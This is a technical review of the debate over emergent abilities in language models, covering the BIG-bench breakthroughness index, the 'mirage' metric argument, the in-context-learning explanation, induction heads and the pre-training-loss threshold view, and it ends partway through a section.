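# Are emergent abilities in language models real? The studies around the "mirage" paper

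## The claim of sudden abilities, the BIG-bench index and the mirage argument

An emergent ability is one that larger language models have, that smaller ones lack, and that would not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The idea drew wide attention in 2022, when researchers at Google and other institutions catalogued tasks on which models performed at chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. In 2023, three Stanford University researchers replied that the jumps were mostly a "mirage" produced by how researchers had scored the answers. The dispute matters for AI safety because a model that gains abilities without warning might also gain dangerous ones. People often conflate three separate questions in this dispute: whether a performance curve is sharp, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether something changes inside the model.

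### Tokens, loss and scaling curves

Language models process text as tokens, short units such as a word, a fragment of a word or a digit. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pre-training, the first phase of training, on a large body of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its numerical weights, of which large models have billions) so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually follows. The remaining error is called the loss, or cross-entropy. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, so a probability of 0.5 means a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 means a loss of 0.11. Pre-training loss is the average loss per token over the training text.

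A scaling curve plots performance against the size of the models or the computation spent on training them, usually on an axis where each step is a tenfold increase. Curves for loss are very regular, and Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, note that they hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. Performance on a particular task may not be as regular. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare loss to seasonal averages, which are easy to forecast even when the weather on a single day, their comparison for task performance, is not.

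Their best-known example is addition. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, came in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the models with questions such as "What is 556 plus 497?" and accepted only the exact answer, 1053. Ganguli and colleagues report that on three-digit addition, every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters was right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model reached 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model reached 80%. OpenAI had trained no model between those two sizes, so the steepest part of the curve is a line drawn between two data points.

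Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that extending the smaller models' trend would not have predicted it. On a scaling curve, performance stays near chance up to some threshold, then rises well above chance. They applied the definition to tasks that a model performs from a few worked examples in its prompt, and to techniques that help only large models, such as asking a model to write out its reasoning.

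One of their examples of unpredictability is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected its architecture or training objective and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, so more scale had been enough. Wei and colleagues do not treat such thresholds as fixed, however. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM succeeded on 14 tasks at which larger models from other families had failed, possibly because of better training data.

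### BIG-bench and its index

Much of the evidence on both sides comes from the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, or BIG-bench, released in 2022, before the mirage paper. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers assembled its 204 tasks. Performance improved smoothly with model size on most tasks, but on others it stayed near zero and then jumped, which the researchers described as "breakthrough" behaviour.

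To sort the tasks they introduced two indices, whose formulas Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) restate in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Take a model family's scores on one task, in order of model size, and call the difference between each score and the next a step. Then:

- breakthroughness = signed range ÷ √(median of the squared steps)
- linearity = signed range ÷ √(mean of the squared steps)

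The signed range is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score comes from a smaller model than the lowest score does. The two indices differ only in that the first formula uses a median and the second uses a mean. A single very large step barely affects a median but raises a mean, so a curve with one jump has a small denominator in the first formula and a large one in the second. The table gives worked examples for three sets of scores, each running from 5% to 90% over four model sizes.

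| Scores (%) | Steps | Breakthroughness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 33.3, 61.7, 90 | 28.3, 28.3, 28.3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5, 10, 20, 90 | 5, 10, 70 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| 5, 6, 5, 90 | 1, −1, 85 | 85 | 1.7 |

In the second row, the squared steps are 25, 100 and 4,900. Their median is 100, the square root of that is 10, and 85 divided by 10 is 8.5. Their mean is 1,675, the square root of that is about 41, and 85 divided by 41 is about 2.1. A straight line scores 3 on both indices because all its steps are equal.

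The third row shows a weakness of the index. The final jump is only somewhat larger than in the second row, but breakthroughness is ten times as high because the early steps are tiny. On a test of 100 questions, a step of one percentage point is one question, so the index can depend heavily on noise among models that cannot do the task at all. If most of the steps are exactly zero, the formula divides by zero.

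Breakthroughness also depends on how many sizes a model family has, so the same score can indicate different things in two families. Straight-line improvement always scores the number of steps between sizes. LaMDA, a Google model family that is prominent in this debate, came in thirteen sizes, so straight-line improvement across all of them would score 12, more than the visible jump in the second row.

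The index measures the shape of a curve, not its predictability. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, trained a small neural network on more than 56,000 BIG-bench results to predict held-out results. It explained 94% of the variance on the tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent and 95% on the rest. One of the most predictable tasks was modified arithmetic, which has high breakthroughness. The network had an advantage that a forecaster of new models lacks, because its training data could show where the jump occurred in other model families, or in the same models with a different number of examples. When Ye and colleagues withheld whole combinations of families and tasks, the explained variance across all tasks fell from 95% to 86%.

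Human judgement also sometimes differs from the index. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, lists a task on the periodic table of elements among BIG-bench's examples of high breakthroughness. Wei and colleagues, who sorted the BIG-bench tasks by hand, classed the same task as smoothly improving.

### How smooth progress can look sudden

The BIG-bench paper had already reported that some jumps disappear under measures that give partial credit. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) turned that observation into a general explanation and tested it. Its argument starts from the premise that loss falls smoothly as models grow.

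1. As models grow, the loss per token falls smoothly, for instance as a power of the number of parameters.
2. The probability *p* of producing the right token therefore rises smoothly, since *p* is the exponential of minus the loss.
3. Suppose that a correct answer has *L* tokens and the score counts only a fully correct answer. If errors on different tokens are independent, accuracy is roughly *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*^*L*.
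4. The expected number of wrong tokens, by contrast, is roughly *L*(1 − *p*), which falls in a straight line as *p* rises.

For a five-token answer, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 increases accuracy from 3% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 0.5. The following table shows the effect along a scaling curve, using invented numbers and a loss that halves each time the model grows tenfold.

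| Parameters | Loss per token | *p* | Accuracy on five tokens | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 0.67 | 13.5% | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 0.82 | 36.8% | 0.9 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 0.90 | 60.7% | 0.5 |

The loss changes gradually across all the sizes, but a reader who saw only the accuracy column would conclude that the two smallest models could not do the task. A short test strengthens that impression, because the smallest model would get about one question in 3,000 right and would almost certainly score zero on a few hundred questions. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a limit of resolution. They add that gaps between the sizes of the largest models make the rise in accuracy look even steeper.

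Multiple-choice tests produce jumps in a different way. A model scores 1 if it gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, a shift in the right option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and that probability, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. It is a continuous metric because it changes gradually with the model's probabilities, whereas exact match and multiple-choice accuracy are thresholded metrics, which give full credit or none.

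The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives an everyday version in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). An athlete in training jumps a little higher every week, but their chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises from almost zero to near certainty within a short period.

GPT-3's jump in addition accuracy could have come from gradual improvement on individual digits. If each digit of a four-digit answer were one token, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to probabilities of about 0.32, 0.53 and 0.95 of getting each digit right. This calculation assumes that errors on different digits are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true. It also works backwards from the results, so nobody could have used it in 2020 to predict the model size at which the jump would occur.

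### The three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Each prompt included two worked examples. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer, and found steady improvement. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers became longer, as *p*^*L* implies.

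The second test was a meta-analysis of BIG-bench, for which Schaeffer and colleagues reused breakthroughness under the name "emergence score". They asked whether high scores depend on the task or the metric. Of 39 metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence on any task in any model family. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand, the cases fell under only 4 metrics, and two of these, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Schaeffer and colleagues then took tasks on which the LaMDA models jumped in multiple-choice accuracy and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This rescoring is the most direct evidence in the meta-analysis, but it covers few tasks. Berti and colleagues count three, and in their reading one of them had shown no jump under the original metric.

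The 92% figure is the share of annotated cases that were scored with two thresholded metrics. It is not the share of jumps that disappear under a continuous metric, because Schaeffer and colleagues did not rescore all of those cases. It also does not show that the remaining cases, fewer than 8%, would survive a continuous metric, since they were scored with two other metrics that may be sharp as well. Zhao and colleagues draw that inference when they cite the paper for the statement that 8% of BIG-bench's high-breakthroughness datasets "remain emergent". The figure also needs a baseline, because if most BIG-bench tasks are scored with the two metrics, most emergent cases will be too, whatever the cause of the emergence.

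For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where to their knowledge nobody had reported any. They trained a series of autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, the same networks appeared to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters gave a similar result when they received credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly. These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose this way.

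The mirage paper's claim became weaker between versions. In the April 2023 preprint, metric choice was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version published at NeurIPS that year, it was "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities", and some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly. Schaeffer's public statements were closer to the preprint. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer concludes that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming".

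### Objections and replies

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. In an appendix, they plotted the loss on the right answer for six BIG-bench tasks that they considered emergent in LaMDA. On all six, the loss improved across the smaller models even while accuracy stayed near chance. They accepted that accuracy can hide such progress, but reported two findings that a purely metric-based explanation must account for. On the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve also bent at the model size where accuracy began to rise sharply. And three written-answer tasks jumped under every metric that BIG-bench provided, including some that give partial credit.

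In reply to the second finding, Schaeffer and colleagues use simulations to show that two of the partial-credit metrics, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, fall steeply when the error rate per token rises only slightly. Both metrics compare an answer with reference texts by counting shared sequences of words. BLEU gives zero to an answer that shares no run of four words with the reference, even if many single words match. A metric can therefore give partial credit without being continuous. The reply does not cover BLEURT, another metric that Wei and colleagues used, and does not address the bend in the loss, which is a continuous metric. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Wei singles out transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend.

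Other critics doubt that token edit distance measures arithmetic ability. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where the answer 2724 is only one edit away but wrong by 7,000. Wei similarly argues that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Both points count against using edit distance to judge whether a model can add. But Schaeffer and colleagues mainly use it to check whether outputs were improving before accuracy rose, and for that it is enough that getting three digits out of four right is unlikely to be luck. Useful performance still jumps, since a person who needs correct sums gains little from the 13-billion-parameter model and a great deal from the one with 175 billion.

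Berti and colleagues also object to how Schaeffer and colleagues presented the accuracy results. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted them first on an ordinary vertical axis and then, with the larger test set, on a logarithmic one, where a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% takes up little space. The critics are right that the rise is still there, but the logarithmic plot supports the narrower point that the smaller models were above zero and improving. Berti and colleagues add that Schaeffer and colleagues claim only a "qualitative" match between theory and data, without error bounds or a statistical test.

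They criticize the cut-off used in the meta-analysis. They report that Schaeffer and colleagues count a case as emergent only when its breakthroughness exceeds 100, a number that the paper's own description of the analysis does not state. They consider this too strict, suggest that values between 20 and 100 might qualify, and give the scores 5, 10, 20 and 90 as an example of a jump that the cut-off would miss. But that series has a breakthroughness of only 8.5, so their lower limit of 20 would miss it too. The problem is more with the index than with the chosen number, because a cut-off low enough to include this series would also include a straight line across the thirteen LaMDA sizes. The count of 5 metrics out of 39 therefore depends on an arbitrary cut-off.

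A smooth metric would matter most if it allowed researchers to forecast the jump. Wei wrote in 2023 that there was no substantial evidence that smooth metrics allow this, and that the 2022 team had not been able to use the steady improvement in loss to predict emergent performance from smaller models. Barak explains that forecasting may be hard because many real tasks require a chain of steps that must all succeed, which sharpens the curve in the same way as a long answer does. Before a model has solved such a task, researchers may also not know how to break it into parts whose progress they could track.

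Schaeffer and Koyejo returned to the problem with a larger group in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They measured how closely the score on each test question tracks the computation spent on training, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one science benchmark, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer, out of everything it could have written, had a correlation with computation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they converted this into the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40% of the questions. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, but switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again.

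They trace the loss of predictability to the wrong options. The right answer's share of the probability depends on how much the model gives to each wrong option, and those amounts fluctuate as models grow, so a forecaster would have to predict them too. The Brier score had removed the jumps in LaMDA's curves, but it did not make performance on individual questions predictable. Its ability to remove jumps is also disputed. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, report thresholds that persist under it, and Zhao and colleagues find that training runs can still separate into successes and failures under continuous metrics.

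## The view that emergent abilities are in-context learning

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?*, accepted the scores cited as evidence of emergent abilities but argued that large models had become better at in-context learning rather than gaining many separate abilities. In-context learning means doing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, give a small example. A large model given the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" answers 12, although the prompt doesn't include the rule, which is to add the two numbers and then add 1.

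### One ability instead of many

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) quotes Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the supposed emergent abilities result from in-context learning combined with memory and linguistic knowledge. For base models, which have had only pre-training, this means that the abilities depend on the examples in the prompt. Many models are also trained further on tasks phrased as instructions, which is called instruction tuning, and can then do many tasks without examples. Lu and colleagues argued that this tuning lets an instruction trigger the same process that examples do in a base model. They called this implicit in-context learning.

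If they are right, the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have a single explanation. As Bonial and colleagues summarize it, in-context learning becomes more powerful as models grow, and a model can solve a task once its in-context learning is powerful enough. Different tasks would become solvable at different model sizes, without the models gaining any new kind of ability.

The mirage argument rests on scoring the same model outputs with a different metric, whereas Lu and colleagues changed the prompt. The two explanations are independent, because whether a jump disappears under a continuous metric doesn't determine whether it comes from in-context learning. Lu and colleagues' claim is mainly about what happens inside the model and leaves open whether performance rises sharply with scale.

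It also relies on a narrower idea of emergence than the original one. By Wei and colleagues' definition, an ability that only large models show can be emergent even if in-context learning explains it. Havlík rejects the narrower idea, arguing that a network does nothing without an input and that nothing at the level of single neurons separates the examples in that input from the question. Havlík therefore sees no basis for crediting an ability to the prompt rather than the model. This is a reasonable objection to the words "not truly emergent", but it does not affect the experiments, because researchers can still compare the same model's answers with and without examples.

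### The experiments without examples

According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Bonial and colleagues report 1,000 experiments. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks. One was Hindu Knowledge, which tests facts about Hindu mythology that a model can recall from memory. The other was Nonsense Word Grammar, which asks for the grammatical role of made-up words. Lu and colleagues attributed success on it to formal linguistic ability, or command of grammar, rather than the functional ability to reason with language.

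Bonial and colleagues make clear that the failures concern base models. Their example is a BIG-bench puzzle about five books on a shelf, with clues such as "The blue book is to the left of the gray book" and a question about which book is leftmost. They report that base models can solve such puzzles only when given examples, while instruction-tuned models can solve them from the question alone.

A base model might also fail because it was trained to continue text, so it may respond to a bare question with another question, or with an answer in the wrong format. According to *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025), Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by using a lenient score that accepts correct answers in different words. But a lenient score cannot help a model that never attempts the task. Examples in the prompt may therefore show the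 model what the task is without giving it the ability to solve it.

Research on wrong labels supports both readings. *Exploring the Relationship Between In-Context Learning and Instruction Tuning* (Duan, Tang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which incorrect labels in the examples hardly mattered, which suggests that examples mainly convey the format. Bonial and colleagues cite work in which researchers swapped "positive" and "negative" in the examples, or replaced them with "Foo" and "Bar". The models sorted film reviews correctly under the new labels, which they could only have learned from the prompt.

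### What the overlap can show

According to Bonial and colleagues, base models given examples solved largely the same tasks as instruction-tuned models given none. The argument about instruction-tuned models rests on this overlap, which Lu and colleagues took as a sign of a common mechanism.

The overlap could also arise because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose 12 of the 22 tasks were easy for any model above a certain quality. Both procedures would then succeed on those 12 and fail on the other 10, and the overlap would be complete even if the procedures relied on entirely different mechanisms inside the model. A base model and its tuned version also share pre-training data and start from the same weights, so similar results are to be expected for that reason too.

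Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, who had all worked on the 2023 paper, extended the comparison by instruction-tuning 90 models, starting from LLaMA-2 and Mistral models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The tuned models' scores correlated significantly with those of base models given examples. On the BIG-bench tasks in the evaluation, some of which Wei and colleagues had called emergent, no tuned model solved a task that the base models could not solve with examples. Both kinds of model also did worse when the researchers translated the prompts into Scottish Gaelic or replaced informative labels such as "Premise" with generic ones such as "Input 1".

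These results make it less likely that instruction tuning adds wholly new abilities, at least in models of that size with that kind of tuning. They do not rule out the simpler explanation, because a prompt in Gaelic is harder for a model regardless of the mechanism it uses. The researchers also acknowledge that the models may have seen some of the test tasks during pre-training.

One experiment by Bigoulaeva and colleagues comes closer to the idea of invisible examples. They trained a model to write its own examples of a task before answering, then gave those examples to a base model. The base model's performance indicated that the tuned model could write useful examples even for new tasks. However, they could not check whether the tuned model's own answers depended on the examples it had written.

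### Comparing the models' internal states

Duan and colleagues ran a more direct test by examining a model's internal states. They gave LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters a question alone, then the same question after an example, and they also put the question to a version of the model that they had tuned on that example. Each time, they recorded the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its next token. The two states that involved the example had a similarity of about 0.9, while neither resembled the state for the question alone. Duan and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is implicit instruction tuning, whereas Lu and colleagues link the two in the opposite direction.

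The result is weaker than it looks. The final state determines the next token, so two conditions that lead to similar answers will tend to have similar final states, however the model reached those answers. In the middle layers, where the model is still computing an answer, the similarity was low. The similarity in final states stayed high even when the example came from a different task, translation into Czech, so it cannot reflect only a shared representation of the task. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the state for the question alone was also similar to the other two. Duan and colleagues usually tuned on a single example, whereas ordinary instruction tuning uses many tasks.

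*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) found that models can reach similar scores while processing questions differently. The study used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to compare models given five examples in the prompt with versions fine-tuned to score about as well. With examples in the prompt, the early layers grouped the questions by subject. After fine-tuning, the later layers grouped them more clearly by the letter of the answer. This weakens the inference that models with similar scores use the same mechanism, although fine-tuning on one test is not the same as instruction tuning.

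The closest test of Lu and colleagues' claim comes from an independent group. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Their method had four steps:

1. They gave a model prompts that specified a task well, either with examples or with an instruction, and recorded the average output of each head.
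2. They gave it uninformative prompts, such as examples with shuffled labels or irrelevant text in place of the instruction.
3. They inserted one head's recorded output at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They picked the 20 heads with the largest effect for examples and the 20 with the largest effect for instructions.

If instructions worked by triggering in-context learning, the two sets of heads should be largely the same. They shared 7 heads in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters and only 4 in those with 8 billion. Even 4 is more than chance would predict, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 on average. The number of shared heads was the same before and after post-training, the stage that includes instruction tuning. Davidson and colleagues infer that post-training adds another way of working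 out the task rather than adapting the one used for examples.

Another of their results favours Lu and colleagues. The summed outputs of the top heads form a "function vector", which can make a model perform a task when researchers add it to the model's internal activity. In three base models, vectors from the instruction-tuned versions raised accuracy on prompts without examples almost to the level they produced in the tuned models. The base models could therefore already do much of what the tuned models did once a vector specified the task. This evidence gives more support to the claim that instruction tuning draws out existing abilities than to the claim that it does so through in-context learning. It comes from about 50 simple tasks and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Davidson and colleagues note that their method may have missed a common representation.

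### Context-directed extrapolation

Bonial and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2023 paper, restated the view in 2025 as "context-directed extrapolation" and revised it in October 2026. They propose that a language model solves tasks by extending patterns from its training data (its "priors"), and that the prompt selects which patterns to use. It does this through examples in base models and can do it through an instruction in tuned models. They present this as a middle position between the views that models only repeat likely word sequences and that models reason as people do.

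The restatement relies less on a single shared mechanism, so Davidson and colleagues' results weaken it less. By its own terms, the account would be incomplete if a model could still apply what it knows to new problems after researchers had changed the context to rule out help from its training data. Bonial and colleagues think the existing evidence supports their account. They cite models that do worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10, and a test of recognizing social blunders on which the best models scored 0.4 and children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82. These results come from 2023 and 2024 papers, and versions of Flan-T5 got the best scores on the blunder test, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

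The condition is also hard to apply. Developers often do not disclose their training data, and without an independent measure of how far a model can extrapolate, a defender could describe almost any success as extrapolation.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues go further and argue that fears of an existential threat from such models are overstated, because the models only extend existing patterns. That does not follow from the in-context learning view alone. If a dangerous ability needs a prompt, anyone who can write the prompt can still use it. Bonial and colleagues also exclude agents and models with tools from their claims, and much of the concern is about those systems.

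### Later models score well without examples

Berti and colleagues object that newer models have made the 2023 experiments out of date. They cite Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 96.4% on a test of school mathematics problems and OpenAI o3's score of 87.7% on PhD-level science questions. Doimo and colleagues report that Llama 3 models that they had not yet fine-tuned scored above 62% on MMLU without examples in the prompt, compared with 25% for guessing.

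High scores alone do not identify the mechanism. MMLU largely tests factual knowledge, which Lu and colleagues already attribute to memory. Claude and o3 had also received extensive further training, possibly on similar tasks, and Lu and colleagues expected tuned models to succeed without examples. The newer scores do undermine any reading of the 2023 results as a limit on what models can do without examples. They also make Lu and colleagues' account depend more on its claim about implicit in-context learning, for which the internal evidence is mixed. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Davidson and colleagues tested reasoning models such as o3, which write out long chains of intermediate steps and so supply much of their own context.

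### In-context learning may itself appear abruptly

Even if in-context learning explains the other abilities, it needs explaining too. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced much of it to induction heads, which continue a pattern that has occurred earlier in the text. An induction head relies on two attention heads in different layers. The earlier one records, at each token, which token came before it. The later one uses those records to find what followed the current token last time, and raises the probability that the model predicts it again.

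"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, since a model that uses context well should predict later tokens better. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed level. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same period. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursley" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had come before "Dursley" earlier in the text.

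Loss is a continuous metric, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create this jump. Experiments on small models also provide causal evidence that induction heads produced it, but the evidence for large models is only correlational. When Olsson and colleagues removed these heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. One-layer models, which cannot normally form induction heads, gained in-context learning after a design change that allowed them to form these heads.

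Later results from very small models are consistent with this view. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), loss fell suddenly as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a model to 19 adjustable quantities, three of which together form an induction head. Training only those three produced the same drop in loss, slightly earlier.

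However, the jump Olsson and colleagues found happens during training, whereas emergent abilities, as Wei and colleagues define them, appear as models get larger. After the jump, the loss difference used to measure in-context learning was about the same in models of many sizes, so it cannot explain jumps such as GPT-3's on addition problems. It also differs from accuracy on a task with examples, which can keep improving after the loss difference has levelled off.

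Other evidence connects in-context learning to model size. According to Berti and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models with 2 to 72 billion parameters used a three-stage mechanism to infer abstract rules from a prompt. Four versions of GPT-2, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, lacked a robust form of the first stage and did poorly on the rules. Bonial and colleagues cite a study of the Pythia models in which in-context learning grew stronger with both size and training.

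Defenders of this view can reply that one growing ability is still a simpler explanation than many unrelated ones. But they offer no way to calculate how strong in-context learning must be for a particular task, or how large a model must be to reach that strength.

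## The view that abilities appear below a threshold of pre-training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues argue that some abilities appear once pre-training loss, which developers already track during training, falls below a threshold, whatever the size of the model.

### Why loss might be a better measure than size

Wei and colleagues defined emergence by comparing smaller models with larger ones, but size is an unreliable measure of how much a model has learned. Meta's LLaMA-13B outperformed GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters and less computation, because Meta had trained it on more text and filtered that text better. Computation is also an imperfect measure, because the same amount can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer, and the two can end up with different losses.

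Pre-training loss reflects both model size and training data, but it isn't guaranteed to predict test scores. It is averaged over a corpus that mostly has little to do with any one test, so two models could have the same loss and be good at different things.

### The training runs

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, and one with 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion. The three models had nearly identical architectures and shared a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and a corpus with four parts English to one part Chinese. The researchers saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 datasets. These covered six kinds of task in both English and Chinese: factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, examinations and mathematical word problems.

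When they plotted scores against loss, the points for all three models fell on the same curve, but plotting scores against computation gave separate curves on most tasks. They then trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. These were finished models rather than snapshots of longer runs, and their scores largely followed the same curves against loss.

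On eight datasets, scores improved from the start, and their correlations with loss were between −0.96 and −0.99. Scores on the other four stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the mathematics test GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

There is less evidence for this threshold than for the shared curves. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four datasets, so they show only the flat part of the curves. Du and colleagues also checked published results for LLaMA and Pythia, another family of open models. Apart from LLaMA-65B early in its training, models with equal loss again had similar scores. But the largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not published LLaMA's scores on those tests over the course of training. The figure of 2.2 therefore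 comes from three training runs on one corpus. The same runs also showed a bend on three BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) supports the general idea with small models that had to recall a sequence from earlier in their input. Larger models learned to resume the sequence after fewer training examples, but all the models did so at a loss of about 0.065. They learned to continue the sequence at a loss just above 0.1, so the two skills had different thresholds.

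### The test with continuous metrics

If the mirage argument explained the threshold, the threshold should disappear under a continuous metric. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the right option and the Brier score. Both improved once loss fell below the threshold. The Brier score had also improved before that, which looks like the hidden progress that Schaeffer and colleagues described, but Du and colleagues argue that this earlier improvement was not progress on the task.

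Their version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the options, where the correct probability is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has an error of 0.75 on the right option and 0.25 on each wrong one, so its score is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

A model can reach that score without learning anything about the questions. Suppose it gives the same four probabilities for every question, and each letter is the right answer equally often. Its average Brier score is then 0.5 plus the sum of the squares of those probabilities, which is lowest when all four are equal. The first and third rows of the table are examples from Du and colleagues, and the other two are invented.

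| Model's behaviour | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always certain of A | 25% | 1.5 |
| Always gives A 0.7 and the others 0.1 each | 25% | 1.02 |
| Always gives each option 0.25 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Certain of one option each time, and right on 40% of questions | 40% | 1.2 |

A model that moved from the first row to the third would halve its Brier score just by losing its preference for A. The last row shows that an overconfident model can know something and still score worse than the 0.75 baseline, so the Brier score alone cannot show that a model has learned nothing. Du and colleagues' case is stronger because accuracy and the probability of the right option did not improve before the threshold either.

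They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had made jumps disappear. They count four such tasks, with two, two, four and five options, and suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. Guessing would then score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, and only the largest model did better than that, as they read the published graph. If so, the smooth curves mostly show models approaching the level of guessing, and the ability still appears only in the largest model. The argument depends on their suspicion about the division, which they base on one score that would otherwise be implausibly low.

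Du and colleagues also reply to a 2023 study by Xia and colleagues, in which the probability of the right answer rose smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks. The probability of the wrong answers also rose, and the two diverged only late in training. A model that assigns a higher probability to every option has become better at predicting that kind of text, but not at choosing between the options.

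### From a loss threshold to a size threshold

Du and colleagues redefine emergent abilities as those that models with higher pre-training loss lack and models with lower loss have. They rescale scores so that guessing earns 0. The score then stays at 0 while the loss *L* is above a threshold η, and rises as *L* falls below η.

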